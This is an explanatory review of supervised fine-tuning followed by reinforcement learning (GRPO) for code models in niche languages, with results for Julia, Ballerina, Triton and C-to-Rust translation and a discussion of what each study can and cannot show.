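A model that almost never writes a working program gives reinforcement learning very little to reward. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at one problem and receives a reward r for each. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

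Suppose two of eight attempts pass the tests and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Unlock the Correlation between Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, ran an early test of whether SFT helps before reinforcement learning. They wrote 100 small Python problems with expert-written solutions, then made longer functions by chaining two to four solutions, each passing its output to the next. Their test set had 1,000 new chains, but every function in those chains was among the 100 used in training.

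After SFT on the 100 functions and only 50 chains, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had a pass@1 of 54.7% on the test. Reinforcement learning then raised this to 72.5% using the 5,000 chains that the 50 came from, and to about 77.5% using 5,000 other chains.

The researchers also skipped SFT and ran reinforcement learning directly on the base model, using the same problems. This model did much worse on the chained functions, which were the target task. But it kept its original ability on HumanEval and MBPP, another collection of ordinary Python problems, where overfitting from SFT had badly damaged the other model's performance.

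SFT was also very sensitive to wording. When the researchers made small changes to the 100 functions and their descriptions before training on them, the score fell from 54.7% to 9.7%. When they only translated the descriptions from Chinese into English, the score was 12.6%.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to removing the supervised stage while keeping the reinforcement learning the same. The staged model had 50 extra chains, but they are very unlikely to explain the whole difference. The larger limitation is that the experiment used one small model on simple Python, and the researchers say the findings may not hold for larger models or other languages.

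### Julia and Ballerina

In July 2026, Samaraweera and colleagues applied the same order to larger models and rarer languages. After SFT on fewer than 1,000 checked examples per language, they ran GRPO on about 500 programming problems, with eight attempts at each. The reward was mostly the share of tests passed, plus a little for code that compiled. If none of the eight attempts earned full marks, they dropped the group from training so that the model would not learn to imitate the best of the failed attempts.

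These are the pass@1 scores for Qwen3-8B:

| Stage | Julia, simple | Ballerina, simple | Julia, contest | Ballerina, contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.0% | 4.4% | 9.0% | 2.9% |
| After SFT | 57.9% | 56.0% | 18.8% | 9.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 68.6% | 49.7% | 39.2% | 25.0% |

The contest scores show why SFT might help the next stage. If every Ballerina attempt had a 2.9% chance of success, only 21% of groups of eight would contain a correct program. At 9.9%, the figure would be 57%. Real problems vary in difficulty, so both figures are probably too high, but the improvement should still be large.

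On the simple Julia problems, SFT taught the model to write valid Julia, but the model still often failed to solve the problem. The share of programs with syntax or compilation errors fell from 45.9% to 0.6%. The share of correct programs rose by only 14 percentage points, because many of the programs that now compiled gave a wrong answer or crashed. Wrong answers rose from 2.5% to 27.7%.

Reinforcement learning reduced the remaining errors. The study gives the final score on the simple Julia problems as 68.6% in one place and 63.5% in another, so the gain over SFT was either about 11 points or about 6.

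After reinforcement learning, the model solved 79 of the 159 simple Ballerina problems, ten fewer than after SFT. Samaraweera and colleagues consider this loss acceptable because the model improved on contest problems, which are much harder. A user who mostly needs simple functions would be better off with the earlier model, so developers should keep the checkpoint from each stage and test them all.

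The researchers chose second-stage problems near the limit of the model's ability, using difficulty ratings from Codeforces, a programming contest site. When they used 500 problems of random difficulty instead, the model scored 52.2% on simple Julia problems, down from 57.9% after SFT alone. The second stage can therefore undo some of the first stage's gains if its problems are too hard or too easy.

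Samaraweera and colleagues conclude that SFT is necessary, but their experiments don't establish this. When they ran reinforcement learning without SFT, they also used problems of random difficulty, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. They also compared the run's rewards, not its final pass rate.

An earlier system called Agnostics used reinforcement learning without SFT on the same base model and scored 61% on simple Julia problems and 25% on contest ones. Both scores are higher than those from SFT alone but lower than those from the full pipeline, and Agnostics used about ten times as many reinforcement learning problems. For Julia, SFT probably reduced the data needed but wasn't essential. It may well be essential for Ballerina, where the base model could write almost nothing, but this comparison includes no Ballerina run without SFT.

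### From one operator to five

In *DRTriton* (March 2026), Guo, Lin and Yang added a third element to this order by making the reinforcement learning problems harder over time. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to convert programs written in PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks, into Triton, a language for writing fast code for graphics chips. This task is a good test case for niche languages because Triton code is scarce and a program can check whether both versions give the same output.

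The researchers began with 61 common PyTorch operators, such as matrix addition, and generated 200 small programs for each. DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, tried to translate all 12,200, and 1,464 of its translations passed the checks. The researchers trained a first model on these and found that it did very badly on certain operators. GPT-5.2 wrote extra examples for those, which brought the total to 2,026 examples, each with a single operator.

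After SFT on these 2,026 pairs, the model went through reinforcement learning on 100,000 synthetic PyTorch programs in three steps: 20,000 with one operator, 60,000 with two, and 20,000 with five. These programs needed no Triton translations, because the checker could compare the model's output with the original. A conventional program generated them, so they didn't contain the themes a language model tends to repeat. It used a constraint solver to make the matrix sizes match.

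The developers moved to harder programs when the model's pass@1 on new programs of the current kind exceeded 50%. The table shows the results at each point on 100 unseen programs of each length:

| Model | One operator | Two | Five | Twenty | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23% | 44% | 73% | 81% | 1.03 |
| After SFT | 30% | 50% | 82% | 95% | 1.05 |
| After one-operator programs | 82% | 92% | 100% | 98% | 1.29 |
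| After two-operator programs | 92% | 98% | 100% | 97% | 1.51 |
| After five-operator programs | 87% | 96% | 99% | 99% | 1.53 |

The longer programs look easier only because of a search step. The search cuts each program into fragments of up to five operators, has the model translate each fragment, and keeps the fastest working version with one fragment translated and the rest left in PyTorch. Without the search, the finished model translated 87% of programs with one operator, 75% with two, 15% with five and none with twenty.

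Even after training on 20,000 five-operator programs, the model couldn't reliably translate programs of that length. Similarly, in the grid experiments, a model that had learned two-step programs mostly failed on three-step ones. The last step of the curriculum also lowered accuracy on short programs from 92% to 87%.

The largest gain came from reinforcement learning on one-operator programs, the same kind the model had just practised in SFT. This is encouraging for reinforcement learning, but that stage used ten times as many programs, which may explain part of the gain. Guo and colleagues also compared two forms of reinforcement learning from the same starting point, but they did not test training without SFT or mixing the three program lengths from the beginning.

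They used SFT because they expected the base model to earn almost no rewards without it. But the base model already translated 23% of the one-operator programs. At that rate, 88% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success if all programs were equally hard. The successes probably cluster on a few easy operators, so SFT could still have been important for the others. Training without SFT would be an easy way to check.

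The model also worked on programs that Guo and colleagues hadn't generated. On the middle level of KernelBench, a collection of neural network programs, it correctly translated 96% of 100 tasks, and 92% ran faster than the original. The study mainly compares it with GPT-5.2, at 23%, but GPT-5.2 didn't have the search step. With the same search, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also got 96% right, and 68% ran faster. The advantage therefore came partly from the search and partly from the training, and neither part can be attributed to the order of the stages.

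### Learning Rust before learning to translate

The most elaborate example of putting the language first is *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-27B for C-to-Rust Code Translation*, from August 2026. Its three stages all adjusted every weight in the model:

1. The model continued its pretraining on Rust code from seven public collections, including code from GitHub and solutions to programming contests. The researchers joined each example's text and code into a plain document, so that this stage would resemble ordinary pretraining.
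2. The model trained on VeruSyn's verified programs and repairs. The researchers hoped that learning to fix a rejected proof would also teach it to fix code after a compiler error.
3. The model trained on pairs of C and Rust programs, many of them solutions to the same LeetCode problem.

The test set has 200 C programs, and a translation counts as correct if it compiles and gives the same output as the original on a set of inputs. The model had up to six attempts and could see the errors from earlier ones. Averaged over five runs, it translated 87.2% of the programs correctly, compared with 72.3% for the base model. GLM-5, with 744 billion weights, scored 84.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.0% when running in Anthropic's coding tool.

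That is a large gain for a model with 27 billion weights, but it can't be attributed to the staging because the researchers never trained the model without one of the stages. They leave that experiment to future work. The paired programs alone might have produced most of the improvement. The contribution of the proof repairs is the most doubtful, since they contain no C and mostly concern annotations that ordinary Rust programs don't have.

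Part of the gain may also come from leakage, since some test programs could resemble training ones. The paired dataset draws on SACTOR, the project that supplied the testing method, and about 120 of the test programs come from CodeNet, a public collection that SACTOR also used.

However, the training lowered the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real problems in software projects, from 72.4% to 70.6%, or by about nine tasks out of 500. The researchers suggest that concentrating on Rust made the model forget some of its general skill.

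The VeruSyn experiments are a better test of whether an earlier stage matters, because the team also trained a model without one. The model trained on verified programs and then on agent records did better than the one trained only on the records, especially on small tasks. The additional programs therefore helped, but the team didn't report a model trained on both kinds of data at once, so the results don't show whether it was better to train on the programs first.

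There is also evidence that a model can be trained without separate stages. *It's All Training* (2026), from the developer PleIAs, describes a synthetic dataset built from 58,698 Wikipedia articles that combines pretraining and later instruction training in a single stage. Dense models with up to 0.6 billion weights, and a larger mixture-of-experts model, performed competitively with open models of similar size. With the same amount of computing, the dataset also gave better results than filtered web text. But these models were trained from scratch on data designed for one stage, so the results may not apply to a developer who starts from a finished base model and a few hundred functions.
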